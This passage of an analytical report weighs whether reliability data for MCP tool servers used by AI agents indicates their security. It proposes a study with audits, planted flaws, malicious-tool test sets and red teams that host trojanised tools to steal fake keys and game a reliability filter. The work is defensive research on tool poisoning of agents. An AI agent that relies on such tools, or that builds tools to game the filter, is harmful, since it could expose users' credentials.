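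The sensible choice is Tool B, with Tool C in reserve once somebody has reviewed its code. If the two fail independently, both are down 0.5% × 2% = 0.01% of the time, which gives the pair the same 99.99% uptime as Tool A. In practice they would do somewhat worse, since both send through the same provider. Switching can also duplicate messages. If Tool B sends a message but times out before confirming it, Tool C may send it again. NSA notes that MCP itself doesn't ensure that repeating a request has no further effect, so the company needs its own check for duplicates.

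### What reliability data is good for

Reliability data is most useful for choosing among tools that already meet the security requirements. If the company's provider offered two servers with the same permissions, uptime alone would be enough to choose the one with 99.9% over the one with 99.5%.

Reliability evidence is also needed for work that can't tolerate outages. If a job uses five tools in turn, each available 99% of the time, and the tools fail independently, it can run without interruption only about 95% of the time. If each tool is available 99.9% of the time, that rises to about 99.5%. Someone planning a hospital's alerts can use these numbers to decide whether to pay for a second supplier. The calculation applies whether faults or attacks cause the outages. This is useful because the NSA warns that some attacks that exhaust a server are hard to distinguish from ordinary heavy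 use.

Reliability evidence can still help reviewers decide which tools to inspect first, but only if they also consider what each tool can access. Suppose an unstable weather tool has a 17% chance of a serious weakness and a steady payroll tool has a 7% chance, matching the shares for drifting and steady servers in the earlier illustration. Suppose also that a breach would cost $100 for the weather tool and $100,000 for the payroll tool. If an attacker exploits every weakness, the expected losses are $17 and $7,000, so the reviewer should start with the payroll tool despite its better reliability record. Between two payroll tools with the same access, the reviewer should inspect the unstable one first.

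### A study that would test the proxy

The study outlined earlier, which would compare uptime with the results of a code audit, could be extended to cover malicious tools as well:

1. Researchers draw a random sample from several registries and monitor every tool for three months. They give the monitor a login where one is required, run local packages on fixed tasks in a sandbox, and record refusals separately from faults.
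2. They calculate the reliability scores and lock the results before anyone inspects the tools.
3. Two auditors who haven't seen the scores examine each tool independently and label it malicious, vulnerable or clean. A third settles disagreements.
4. The researchers analyse malicious and vulnerable tools separately.

"Clean" would mean only that the auditors found nothing. To estimate what they miss, the researchers could include some tools with planted flaws. If the auditors caught 80 of 100 such tools, a group in which they labelled 10% of tools as vulnerable would probably contain about 12.5% vulnerable tools, assuming that real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones.

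By the earlier estimate, about 2,000 tools would be enough to detect a modest link between reliability and vulnerability. Malicious tools would be harder to study because they may be rare. Huang and colleagues mention MCPCorpus, a collection of 13,875 servers that could provide part of the sample. If malicious servers are as rare as the malicious models that Ali and Case found, about 3 in 10,000, the whole collection would contain about four. Researchers would have to monitor many more tools and keep the records for years. Whenever someone exposed a malicious tool, researchers could compare its earlier record with those of ten clean tools of the same age and purpose. This method would still miss malicious tools that nobody exposes.

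Artificial malicious tools would be easier to obtain. Huang and colleagues describe AutoMalTool, which generates them automatically, and MCPTox, which contains 1,312 malicious test cases built on 45 live servers. But if the researchers host these tools themselves, they also decide how reliable the tools are, so the study would measure only their choice of server.

A better approach is to recruit two teams of attackers and give them the same budget. Each team builds and hosts trojanised tools in a closed test registry, where simulated users hold fake access keys. Both teams earn money for stolen keys, but only one knows how the reliability score works and that users will choose tools by it. Suppose that 90% of clean tools pass the threshold, along with 60% of the uninformed team's tools and 95% of the informed team's. If a tool had a 1% chance of being malicious before the test, a pass would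 lower that chance to 0.67% with uninformed attackers but raise it slightly, to 1.05%, with informed ones. Directory operators who saw only the first result might adopt a filter that stops working once attackers learn of it.

The researchers should say in advance what result would justify using the score for ranking, screening or admission. Admission needs the strictest test. If auditors examined 300 randomly chosen tools that had passed and found none unsafe, the rule of three would put the 95% upper bound on the share of passing tools that are unsafe at 1%, assuming the auditors missed nothing. An agent using 20 such tools could still have up to an 18% chance of using an unsafe one.

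The study should also test whether reliability adds anything to the checks a careful user would already make. One model would predict the labels from code scans, provenance and permissions, and a second would use the same information plus uptime and success rate. If the second predicted no better on tools that neither model had seen, reliability could be related to security but still be useless as extra evidence. If it did predict better, the researchers should repeat the comparison after directories have adopted the score and developers and attackers have had time to respond to it.
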